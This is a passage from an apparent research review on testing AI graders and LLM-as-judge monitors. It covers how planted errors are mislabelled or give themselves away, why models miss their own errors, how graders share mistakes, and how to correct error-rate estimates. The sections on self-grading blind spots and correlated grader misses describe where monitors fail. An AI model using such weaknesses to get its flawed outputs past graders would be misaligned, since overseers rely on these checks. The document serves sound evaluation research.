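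*FREA* includes a similar experiment with graders. The researchers continued training BARTSmiles with and without the program's reactions as negatives, keeping everything else the same. Adding these negatives raised its AUROC by 9.0 points on the program's changes and 2.6 points on the model-written edits, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the real proposals. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each version had only one training run. The contrast was larger for a version trained directly to separate recorded reactions from generated ones. Its AUROC was 98.8 on generated reactions that it had not seen in training, but 67.8 on the retrosynthesis models' proposals.

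*HalluPeer* is a partial exception, because training on planted errors improved results on real reviews. Qwen3-32B's false-alarm rate fell from 29.5% to 22.1% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 34.0% to 23.1%, while both models found slightly more of the real errors. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the good reviews.

All the synthetic errors in Wu and colleagues' main experiment were generated by rules. Errors written by a more capable model might have been closer to natural ones, but when the researchers tried prompting models for errors early on, they found it hard to get usable results. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked implausible.

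## Whether the negatives are wrong, and whether they give themselves away

A model asked for a plausible wrong answer sometimes writes a correct one. A good grader accepts it, but the test counts this as a missed error, so the measured catch rate is too low. The model may also write an answer that is wrong but easy to recognise as a fake, for instance because it is unusually vague. A grader can reject such an answer without checking its content, which makes the measured catch rate too high.

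### Supposed errors that are correct

The chemists who labelled *FREA* found that 32 of the 87 model-written edits (37%) left the reaction feasible. GPT-5.4 wrote 15 of these (out of its 45 edits) and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 17 (out of 42). The program made this error less often, in 33 of 289 cases (11%). Its error rate was about 7% for three of its five methods but 23% for the method that applies a different reaction rule to get a new product.

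The models' instructions to keep each reaction superficially coherent may explain part of this difference, because an edit that leaves a reaction looking reasonable can easily leave it workable too. If so, label errors partly result from making planted errors hard to detect. The definition of feasibility is also lenient. A reaction counts as feasible if some reasonable conditions would yield the product in a form that chemists can isolate, even as a minor product, so an edit can make a reaction much worse without making it infeasible. The chemists judged 79 of the 93 laboratory records with a yield of zero feasible, because other conditions might have worked.

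Natural errors may also turn out to be correct answers, because a person or a program has to decide that they are errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes by the graders that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. In one of these studies, 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems were correct.

That figure comes from Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They examined answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had collected as wrong because they did not match the answer key. Eight of the first 20 they inspected were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key gave only one, and sometimes the checking program didn't recognise a right answer in a different format. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and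 used a program and GPT-5 to check whether the collected answers matched any on the list. They excluded 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems.

The true share could be somewhat higher or lower. If it were 16.4%, a random 20 would include eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time, so the clean-up may have missed some. However, a final check of 100 cases found no mistakes. GPT-5 Pro may also have listed some invalid answers, in which case the clean-up removed answers that really were wrong. The label errors mattered because earlier researchers had used this set to argue that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. After the clean-up, a model trained on the wrong answers scored 9 percentage points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on correct answers.

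Label errors of this kind become more common as models improve. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematics recognise 86–93% of correct answers on average and very rarely accept a wrong one. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 7% of the correct ones, and a model answers 1,000 questions. If the model gets half of them right, the checker rejects 500 wrong answers and 35 correct ones, so 6.5% of the rejections are label errors. If the model gets 95% right, the checker rejects 50 wrong answers and about 67 correct ones, so most of the rejections are label errors. The review includes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

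A planted error can also be the wrong kind. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write chest X-ray reports and faulty versions of them. A radiologist and a trainee checked 198 faulty reports, each meant to contain one specific error.

| Requested error | Inserted properly |
|---|---|
| Left and right confused | 63 of 66 (95%) |
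| A misheard term, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion" | 58 of 70 (83%) |
| A conclusion that reverses a finding, such as "no evidence of emphysema" | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| A changed detail, such as lung volumes that go down in the findings and up in the conclusion | 8 of 14 (57%) |

GPT-4 was most reliable when it only had to swap one word for another. When it failed to reverse a finding, it had usually left the finding out of the conclusion instead. A report with such an omission may still be faulty, but a grader that spotted the omission would get no credit for catching a reversed finding, which would distort any results broken down by type of error. The rate in the last row is also very uncertain, since 8 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate between 29% and 82%.

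### What label errors do to a catch rate

Let e be the share of supposed negatives that are really good responses, c the grader's true catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. The grader rejects a share c of the real negatives and a share f of the mislabelled ones, so:

observed rejection rate = (1 − e)c + ef

In *FREA*, 37% of the model-written edits that were supposed to be wrong were actually good (e = 0.37). Given 100 such edits, a good grader that rejects 90% of wrong edits (c = 0.9) and 10% of good ones (f = 0.1) would reject, on average, 56.7 of the 63 wrong edits and 3.7 of the 37 good ones. It would therefore appear to catch about 60% of errors when it catches 90%.

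The observed rate is lower than c by e(c − f), which is e times Youden's J. This gap is larger for graders that are better at separating good responses from bad ones, as the table shows for e = 0.37.

| Grader | True catch rate | False-alarm rate | Apparent catch rate | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 63% | 37 |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 60% | 30 |
| Harsh and inaccurate | 85% | 75% | 81% | 4 |
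| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The perfect grader loses the most because it correctly accepts all 37 mislabelled responses, and the test counts each one as an error. The harsh grader wrongly rejects most of them and gets credit for it. Its score still falls slightly, because mislabelling raises a score only if the grader flags good responses more often than bad ones. But it gains relative to the others, moving from 5 points behind the good grader to 21 points ahead.

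If the chemists had not checked the model-written edits in *FREA*, Claude Opus 5 would have appeared to catch 72% of the errors and Chemformer 86%, although Claude separates good edits from bad ones much better (a J of 0.52 against 0.28).

Rearranging the formula gives the true catch rate, c = (observed rate − ef) / (1 − e), but the result is very sensitive to e. An audit that finds 32 of 87 responses to be good is compatible with a true share of good responses from about 27% to 48%. For the good grader above, this puts the corrected catch rate between 79% and an impossible 107%. The formula also requires the false-alarm rate on the mislabelled responses, which may differ from the rate on ordinary good ones. With enough expert time, it is much better to find the mislabelled responses and exclude them from the count.

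### Signs that an error was planted

A telltale sign is any feature, apart from the error itself, that is more common in responses with planted errors than in good responses. A grader trained on planted errors can learn to use any such sign, even a harmless one like a favourite phrase. A grader that only follows a prompt isn't told which responses in the test are bad, so it benefits mainly from signs it already treats as faults, such as garbled or evasive text.

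In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied whether model-written hard negatives are recognizable in training data for search models. A hard negative here is a document that looks relevant to a query but doesn't provide what the user needs. For each of 2,000 queries from a Chinese dataset, they took 15 such documents from a real collection and had a language model write three more. They then converted all the texts to lists of numbers and clustered similar texts. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. None of the other kinds of text formed clusters of their own.

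These isolated negatives were more often too general (by 25 percentage points) or off topic (by 14 points) than the generated negatives that had mixed with other texts, and they tended to follow templates. The ones that mixed in more often got a specific fact wrong, such as a name. Of the 1,085 queries that had a negative in an isolated cluster in at least one of three runs, only 281 had one in all three, so particular queries were not the main cause of the isolation.

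Adding the generated negatives to the collected ones made the search model worse on three of four benchmarks. During training, the weight of each generated negative fell more than a thousandfold. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognise a document's source instead of its relevance. The problem seems fixable. In their improved method, a model identifies the reasons a document answers a query and changes one of them, and the training procedure discourages the search model from using the source as a shortcut. This method beat the collected negatives on all four benchmarks.

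The study trained search models and did not test graders, so the 24% does not estimate how many planted errors a grader could recognise. A generated negative can also mix with other texts in this analysis and still have signs that a trained model could learn.

*PARALLAX* (2026) is closer to the problem of testing graders. It compares methods that detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity with a baseline that uses only the surface text of the answer. On benchmarks with ready-made answers, such as HaluEval, the baseline reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.98, but on answers that models had written freely, it was no better than chance. The baseline's results also explained 81% of the variation in the other methods' results on the ready-made answers, compared with 8% on the freely written ones. A method that appears to detect hallucinations on a benchmark like HaluEval may therefore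 only be detecting surface differences in the text.

*FREA* describes a classifier trained on 58 simple properties of each reaction, such as the change in the number of bonds. It separated the program's reactions from recorded ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.985, depending on the program's method. Its average AUROC was only 0.71 for separating reactions the chemists labelled feasible from those they labelled infeasible. These properties therefore predict a reaction's source much better than its feasibility.

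### Answers cut off after a few words

Some defects in planted errors make graders look worse than they are. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which language models wrote two answers about each of a set of Turkish Wikipedia passages, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. Three graders had to choose the faithful answer. When DeepSeek wrote the answers, the grader GLM chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark.

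A setting in Ballı's code made GLM appear much worse at grading in Turkish. The graders only had to reply "A" or "B", so Ballı had limited their output to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the same limit also applied to the answers DeepSeek wrote and cut its wrong answers off after a few words. The gap in GLM's grading persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. An experiment with Gemini as the writer seemed to confirm that the combination of DeepSeek and GLM was responsible, but changing the writer made a difference because Gemini ran on separate code with no such limit. When Ballı raised the limit for the answers to 300 tokens, the gap disappeared.

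GLM's low score may have come from fragments that ended before they contradicted anything. An answer that consists only of a polite opening is not false, so labeling it wrong is close to a label error. But Gemini chose correctly on 99% of the same items, perhaps because it picked complete answers over fragments, in which case the negatives were given away by being incomplete.

Faulty wording can have similar effects. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), a pilot study suggested that a grader heavily penalised answers with hedges such as "probably". After the researchers repaired their multilingual answer templates and added quality checks, this penalty largely disappeared, and the grader judged 99.8% of single answers correctly. But when choosing between two equally correct answers, it picked the more assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Label errors are therefore more serious in tests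 that use pairs of answers, because tone may decide the choice if the supposed error is also correct. A model asked for a convincing error will probably write it in a confident tone.

### How to check a test set

Expert review is the most direct way to find label errors, and it works best when the experts don't know which responses are supposed to be wrong. For *FREA*, two chemists practised on 50 reactions and used their disagreements to improve the guidelines. They then labelled 759 more independently and agreed on 77.9% of them (a kappa of 0.55). They settled 119 of their 168 disagreements through discussion, and the benchmark leaves out the other 49. Some of the remaining labels are probably still wrong. Sun and colleagues had two radiologists review 200 real reports in which models had flagged an error. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another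 64.

A much smaller review can find obvious defects. Ballı recommends reading 15–20 raw responses from each model or setting before calculating any statistics, and reporting how long the responses are. This would almost certainly reveal a fault like the five-token limit. It is less useful for finding rare label errors, because a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none when 5% of the responses are mislabelled.

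A program can partly check mechanical edits. Ballı replaced a number in Turkish sentences but deliberately left 20 of the 50 unchanged, and a simple comparison with the originals found all 20. Ballı considers this an important advantage of mechanical edits over errors that a model writes. But the comparison shows only that the text has changed, not that it is wrong. In *FREA*, the program's reactions all differed from the recorded ones, yet 11% were still feasible.

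Researchers can test whether errors are detectable from the responses alone by training a classifier without the question or source and testing it on new responses. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) applies this check to a detector of hallucinations in Sinhala-to-English translations. A classifier that saw only the English reached an AUROC of 0.850 on planted errors, partly because some translations were clumsy or had a word replaced by its opposite. The full detector, which also saw the Sinhala, reached 0.970. When the researchers removed the Sinhala or replaced it with another sentence, the detector fell to about chance and flagged every translation, so it wasn't relying on the English alone. Still, the English-only classifier achieved most of the detector's advantage over chance without being able to check the translations against their source, so the 0.970 score is less impressive than it looks.

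A classifier that doesn't see the question can score highly even when the test is sound. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is recognisably false whatever the question was, and a grader is right to reject it. Running the same classifier on natural errors helps show whether the test is faulty. If the classifier does much better on planted errors, as the baseline in *PARALLAX* did on ready-made answers, the planted errors are probably easier to recognise for reasons that won't help a grader in use.

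Another check is to have the model that writes the errors rewrite the good answers too, so that both have its style. If the rewritten answers are still correct but a grader flags them more often than the originals, the style is affecting its verdicts. Gatti Pinheiro's TruthEval partly does this, because one model writes both the faithful paraphrase and the false versions of each answer. Rewriting does not control for signs that come from the request to be wrong, such as vagueness. Negatives that an audit finds to be correct are worth keeping as extra good responses because they do control for such signs, since the same model wrote them in response to the same request. In *FREA*, such responses were the evidence that Claude Opus 5 tends to reject altered reactions even when they are feasible.

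Researchers can also check whether a trained grader has merely learned one model's habits by testing it on errors written by other models. Lin and colleagues trained graders on errors written by Qwen3-32B, and the graders did about as well on errors written by two other models. This suggests that they weren't relying mainly on Qwen3-32B's habits. But the error types and procedure stayed the same, so the graders could still have relied on signs that came from those.

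Checking for both faults is important because they can cancel out. Suppose a grader would catch 70% of real errors, but telltale signs raise its catch rate on planted ones to 85%. If 20% of the supposed negatives are in fact good responses, and the grader flags 10% of those, it appears to catch 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10% = 70%, which matches the true rate only by coincidence. A developer who removed the label errors but left the telltale signs would get 85%, a worse estimate than the original.

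## What changes when the same model writes the errors and grades them

Having one model write a test's errors and then grade them is convenient, but it can bias the catch rate in either direction, depending on whether the model made the errors by mistake or on request.

A model that makes an error because it has learned something false will probably accept the same error when grading, so it will tend to catch a smaller share of its own natural errors than of another model's. When the model is instructed to write an error, it could usually have given the right answer, so its catch rate on these errors may look too high. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* also warns about this kind of circularity.

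Models sometimes struggle to detect errors they were told to write. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had six models write faulty replies to conversations, for instance by confusing one person or product with another. Each model then graded its own faulty replies along with good ones. The average F1 was 0.613, while a coin toss would score 0.60 because the data had three faulty replies for every good one. The models date from 2024 or earlier. None graded another model's errors, so the result doesn't show whether those would have been easier or harder to detect.

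### Mistakes that models share

A grader can share a writer's false beliefs even when the two are different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

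Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the test itself. Question writers choose plausible wrong options, and any mistakes in the answer key would make accurate models appear to share errors when both were right.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge gives credit whenever another model's answer matches its own, which produces a predictable bias:

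judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a judge marks answers right when they match its own, and its own answers are right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 5 that the judge got wrong, and shares 9 of the judge's wrong answers. It loses 5 points and gains 9, so it scores 64. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge got wrong, and shares 5 of the judge's wrong answers. It loses 12 points and gains 5, so it scores 83. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models: judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

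This applies most directly to graders that solve the problem and compare answers. A grader that reads the reasoning might notice a mistake it would have made. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models that read a solution and reasoned about it before giving a verdict. Models that solved the tasks better tended to accept a larger share of the wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

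One possible reason is that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If these checks work, the remaining errors are ones the model failed to notice, and it will often miss them again as a grader. When a model is instructed to write an error, it leaves the error in on purpose, so this checking doesn't remove it.

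### Whether graders favour their own errors

A model's low catch rate on its own errors doesn't prove that it misses them because it wrote them. In Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions by three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest catch rate on its own solutions. But Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to catch.

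Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these explanations using questions about medical images. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets, and each model then graded all 20,394 wrong answers, without knowing who had written them. This gave 122,364 verdicts. The researchers fitted a regression of this form:

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = grader + writer + dataset + own (only if the grader wrote the answer)

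The grader term allows for some models being more lenient than others, and the writer term for some models' errors being easier to accept. The regression also allows for differences between questions, between individual answers, and in how hard each question is for each grader. The researchers estimated the remaining term, "own", separately for each grader and reported it as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean that authorship made no difference.

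The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into percentages for a hypothetical grader that accepts 60% of comparable errors that other models wrote.

| Grader | Odds ratio for own errors | Own errors accepted, if 60% for others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 89% |
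| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 93% |

All six effects were statistically significant, which is strong evidence that these models are worse at catching their own errors. But part of the effect is a general preference for their own answers. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 17.6 percentage points when the answers were wrong and about 10.5 points when they were right. Grading their own answers therefore lowered both their catch rate and their false-alarm rate, and reduced Youden's J by about 7 points on average. This reduction varied widely between models, and two of the six showed no sign of it.

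Jin and colleagues also tested whether the graders went wrong because they saw the proposed answer. They had each model solve questions again without showing it its earlier wrong answer. Across 1,503 cases, the models corrected themselves in only 8.3% and gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 75.7%. This fits the idea that a model misreads the image the same way each time. The models were small and the task was specialised, so the effect could be weaker in leading models.

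### Errors in a model's own output and in a user's message

A model can also treat an error differently depending on where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. In the simplest case, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The study measures the "blind spot" as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

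A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models not specially trained in reasoning was 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The blind spot probably arises because the example conversations used to train such models rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

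Most graders receive the response in the user's message, so this blind spot should affect them much less than a model that reviews its work partway through a reply. But moving errors into the user's message helped far less when the errors were natural. When Tsui did this with mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models weren't asked to grade anything, so explicit instructions might raise these figures. The result still suggests that grading in a fresh session does little to catch errors that come from missing knowledge.

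### Graders with different designs can make the same mistakes

A grader from another company, or one that works differently, may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two graders that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven collections of rated responses and checked how three language models had graded the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong verdict on similar items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

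Some of these mistakes may be defensible. Where several people had rated the responses, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. The graders may also have learned from related sources. For example, the Decider's training code labels some of its examples with a model from the same family as one of the three language models. Rao and Callison-Burch found that sending Jev's less confident verdicts to one of these language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader.

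Shared mistakes also weaken the evidence from a panel of graders, such as several models voting on whether a planted error is really wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check labels for online shopping, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between graders' errors was 0.36, so 21 graders were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families helped but left much of the correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten graders is worth about 3.5 independent votes.

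### What a second model adds

Graders share more mistakes than chance would predict, but most of their mistakes can still be different. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether research reports and records of coding agents met specific written requirements. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records.

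If "overlap" means the share of two models' combined mistakes that both of them made, and the models err about equally often, these figures imply that one model is wrong on about 28% of the reports that another gets wrong, compared with roughly 7% of reports overall. For coding, the figures are about 34% and 13%. The mistakes are clearly related, but a second model would still be right on most of the items that the first got wrong.

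Differences in strictness may account for some of the low overlap. On coding, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to reject work that met the requirement, while Gemini and Claude tended to accept work that didn't. These two kinds of mistake can't occur on the same item, so the overlap between missed errors alone, which is what matters for a catch rate, could be considerably higher.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many more planted errors a second review finds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then inserted five errors into each. In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

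However, GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Of 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Reviews by different models also overlapped only slightly less than reviews by the same model. Two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either had found, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%.

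Song's results don't suggest that Claude had a large advantage in finding errors it had been instructed to write. Claude inserted every error, yet it found an average of only 27% of them per review, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. The scoring may have been unfair to Claude, because a program matched each review to the list of errors partly by keywords, and the list was in Korean while many of Claude's reviews were in English.

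### A design that crosses writers with graders

To measure the effect of shared authorship, a test needs several models that each act as both writer and grader. Jin and colleagues used such a design for natural errors. It can include instructed errors as well:

1. Give at least three models the same questions, and collect their right and wrong answers.
2. Ask each model for plausible wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly.
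3. Have people confirm which answers are wrong, without telling them where each answer came from.
4. Have every model grade every answer in a fresh session, again without naming the writer.

The table shows invented catch rates on natural errors for three models, with each model's results on its own errors in bold.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by A | **65%** | 70% | 60% |
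| Errors by B | 70% | **60%** | 50% |
| Errors by C | 85% | 75% | **45%** |
| Expected catch rate on own errors | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Own-error excess (points) | 15 | 0 | 20 |

The own-error excess is how far a grader's catch rate on its own errors falls below what the other results predict. Grader C catches 10 points fewer of grader B's errors than of grader A's, which suggests that B's errors are about 10 points harder to catch. B catches 70% of A's errors, so it should catch about 60% of its own. It does catch 60%, so difficulty accounts for the gap and B has no excess. A catches 70% of B's errors, so it should catch about 80% of its own, which are easier. It catches only 65%, an excess of about 15 points. Odds ratios are a better measure than percentage points near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move.

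With only two models, the design can show the average excess but not which grader is responsible for it. In JudgeBench, for example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both graded pairs of answers written by each model. They averaged 59.1% on each other's pairs and 50.7% on their own, a difference of 8.4 points.

The same table for instructed errors would show whether the excess depends on how the errors arose. If a model grades with the same false beliefs that caused its natural errors, but can correctly answer the questions it was told to get wrong, the excess should be large for natural errors and near zero, or even negative, for instructed ones. A third table, of false-alarm rates on good answers, would show how much of the excess comes from models generally preferring their own answers.

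Each excess combines several catch rates, so estimating it takes a lot of data. With 100 errors by each model, the estimate would be uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction. Detecting an excess of 10 points would require several hundred errors from each model.

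## From a score on hard cases to an error rate in use

A developer might find that a grader catches 60% of the errors in a difficult test, and then use it to monitor a model's ordinary responses. If the grader flags 22% of those responses, the developer will want to know how many are actually bad. That depends on how often the grader catches ordinary errors, which the difficult test doesn't measure.

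### Catch rates depend on the mix of cases

Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones. If 90% of the errors in a collection are obvious, it catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of them. If 90% are subtle, it catches 54.5%. In general, when a share w₁ of the errors is of one kind, w₂ of another and so on, and the grader catches a share c₁ of the first kind and c₂ of the second, its overall catch rate is

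c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

The false-alarm rate depends in the same way on the mix of good responses.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) studied 1,781 women who had a smear test for cervical cancer, followed by a closer examination and, if that found anything abnormal, a biopsy. The smear test's accuracy varied with the women's age, their human papillomavirus test result and the setting of the study. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, which examines the diagnosis of a stomach infection from tissue samples, points out that a test's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) also depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin,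 2016) reports that a test developed in a high-risk population typically catches a smaller share of cases in a lower-risk one, but also raises fewer false alarms.

Random edits, much like severe cases, make a grader look better than it will be in use, while a hard set usually makes it look worse.

A developer who knows how often each kind of error occurs in use could put those shares into the formula above. Similarly, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests that future work could measure a grader's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correct the results within each group and then combine them. This works only if errors of the same kind are about equally hard to catch in the test and in use, which may not have been true of Venkat and Anjali's planted and real errors.

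### Keeping only the errors that one grader misses

Some hard sets contain errors that a particular grader failed to catch, so they are hard for that grader by construction, but not necessarily for others.

Suppose graders A and B each catch 80% of 1,000 errors, and their misses are independent. A misses 200 errors, and B catches 160 of those. On a test made of these 200 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although the two are equally good.

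In practice, graders' misses tend to be correlated. If both graders miss a share m of all errors and the correlation between their misses is φ, the share of A's misses that B also misses is

m + φ(1 − m)

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between three graders from different model families on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The table uses these correlations in the example, where m is 0.2.

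| Correlation between misses | A's score on the selected errors | B's score on the selected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0% | 80% |
| 0.29 | 0% | 57% |
| 0.38 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 0% | 0% |

When a test set contains only errors that grader A missed, grader B's score on it depends more on how closely B resembles A than on how good B is. A's own score gives no information, since even a grader that caught 99% of errors would score 0% on the ones it missed. If A's verdicts vary from run to run, it will catch some of these errors on a second attempt, and that second score gives some idea of how many were hard for A and how many it missed by chance.

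Selection also raises the share of mislabeled responses. If 20 of the 1,000 supposed errors are actually correct responses and A has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the mislabeled share rises from 2% of the original set to about 9% of the selected one.

### Eighteen models and the tests they filtered

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four English test sets, used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out the easy examples, and tested all 18 models on what remained. The models were answering questions, not grading responses, but the task in two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a claim against a source.

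The filter worked as follows:

1. Train the filtering model on part of the task's training data, and use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only those numbers.
3. Remove each test example that a large enough share of the classifiers gets right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few examples.

The tests became harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Guessing would score about 33%.

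The models' ranking also changed with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters compressed all the scores into a range of about 35–45%, so a few examples could move a model several places. Some of the instability is therefore noise, which any test will have if nearly every model is close to guessing. On the other two sets, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order depended on the filter.

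The filter's effect was worst for models related to it. When the filter and the tested model had started from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. The researchers had trained the two separately for the task, so a shared starting model was enough to cause the drop. In the example above, the misses of a model closely related to A would correlate strongly with A's.

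The filters also tended to keep examples on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each example in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers agreed about the examples it kept. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. This is a serious problem for a test of graders, because the supposedly correct verdict may be doubtful in the cases that decide the ranking.

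Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model. In one, ANLI, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large in the last two rounds. Most models scored about as well as guessing on those rounds, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly worse than guessing. There is less evidence here because few such datasets exist.

The models in the study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but the selection effect doesn't depend on their size. Filtering with several unrelated models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would not fix the low agreement between annotators, which appeared with every filter.

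### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If b is the true share of bad responses, c the grader's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is cb + f(1 − b). Solving for b gives

true bad share = (observed bad share − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The paper writes it in terms of correct responses instead of errors, but the two versions are equivalent. The denominator is Youden's J.

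Suppose 20% of a model's responses are bad, and the grader has a catch rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. It flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% of all responses. The table shows what a developer would conclude from this 22% using different values of c.

| Where the catch rate comes from | c | Estimated bad share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.90 | 20% |
| A hard set | 0.60 | 31% |
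| Random edits | 0.99 | 18% |

The hard set makes the model look much worse than it is because the formula corrects for a 40% miss rate, when the grader missed only 10% of the errors. Random edits make the model look slightly better than it is. In each case, the estimate equals the true share multiplied by the ratio of the true J to the assumed J, so the hard set inflates the estimate by a factor of 0.85/0.55, or about 1.5, whatever the true share.

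A hard set doesn't always lead to an overestimate, because it may also contain good responses that are hard to grade. If the grader had a false-alarm rate of 0.15 on those, and the developer used that rate with the catch rate of 0.6, the estimate would be (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.6 − 0.15) = 16%.

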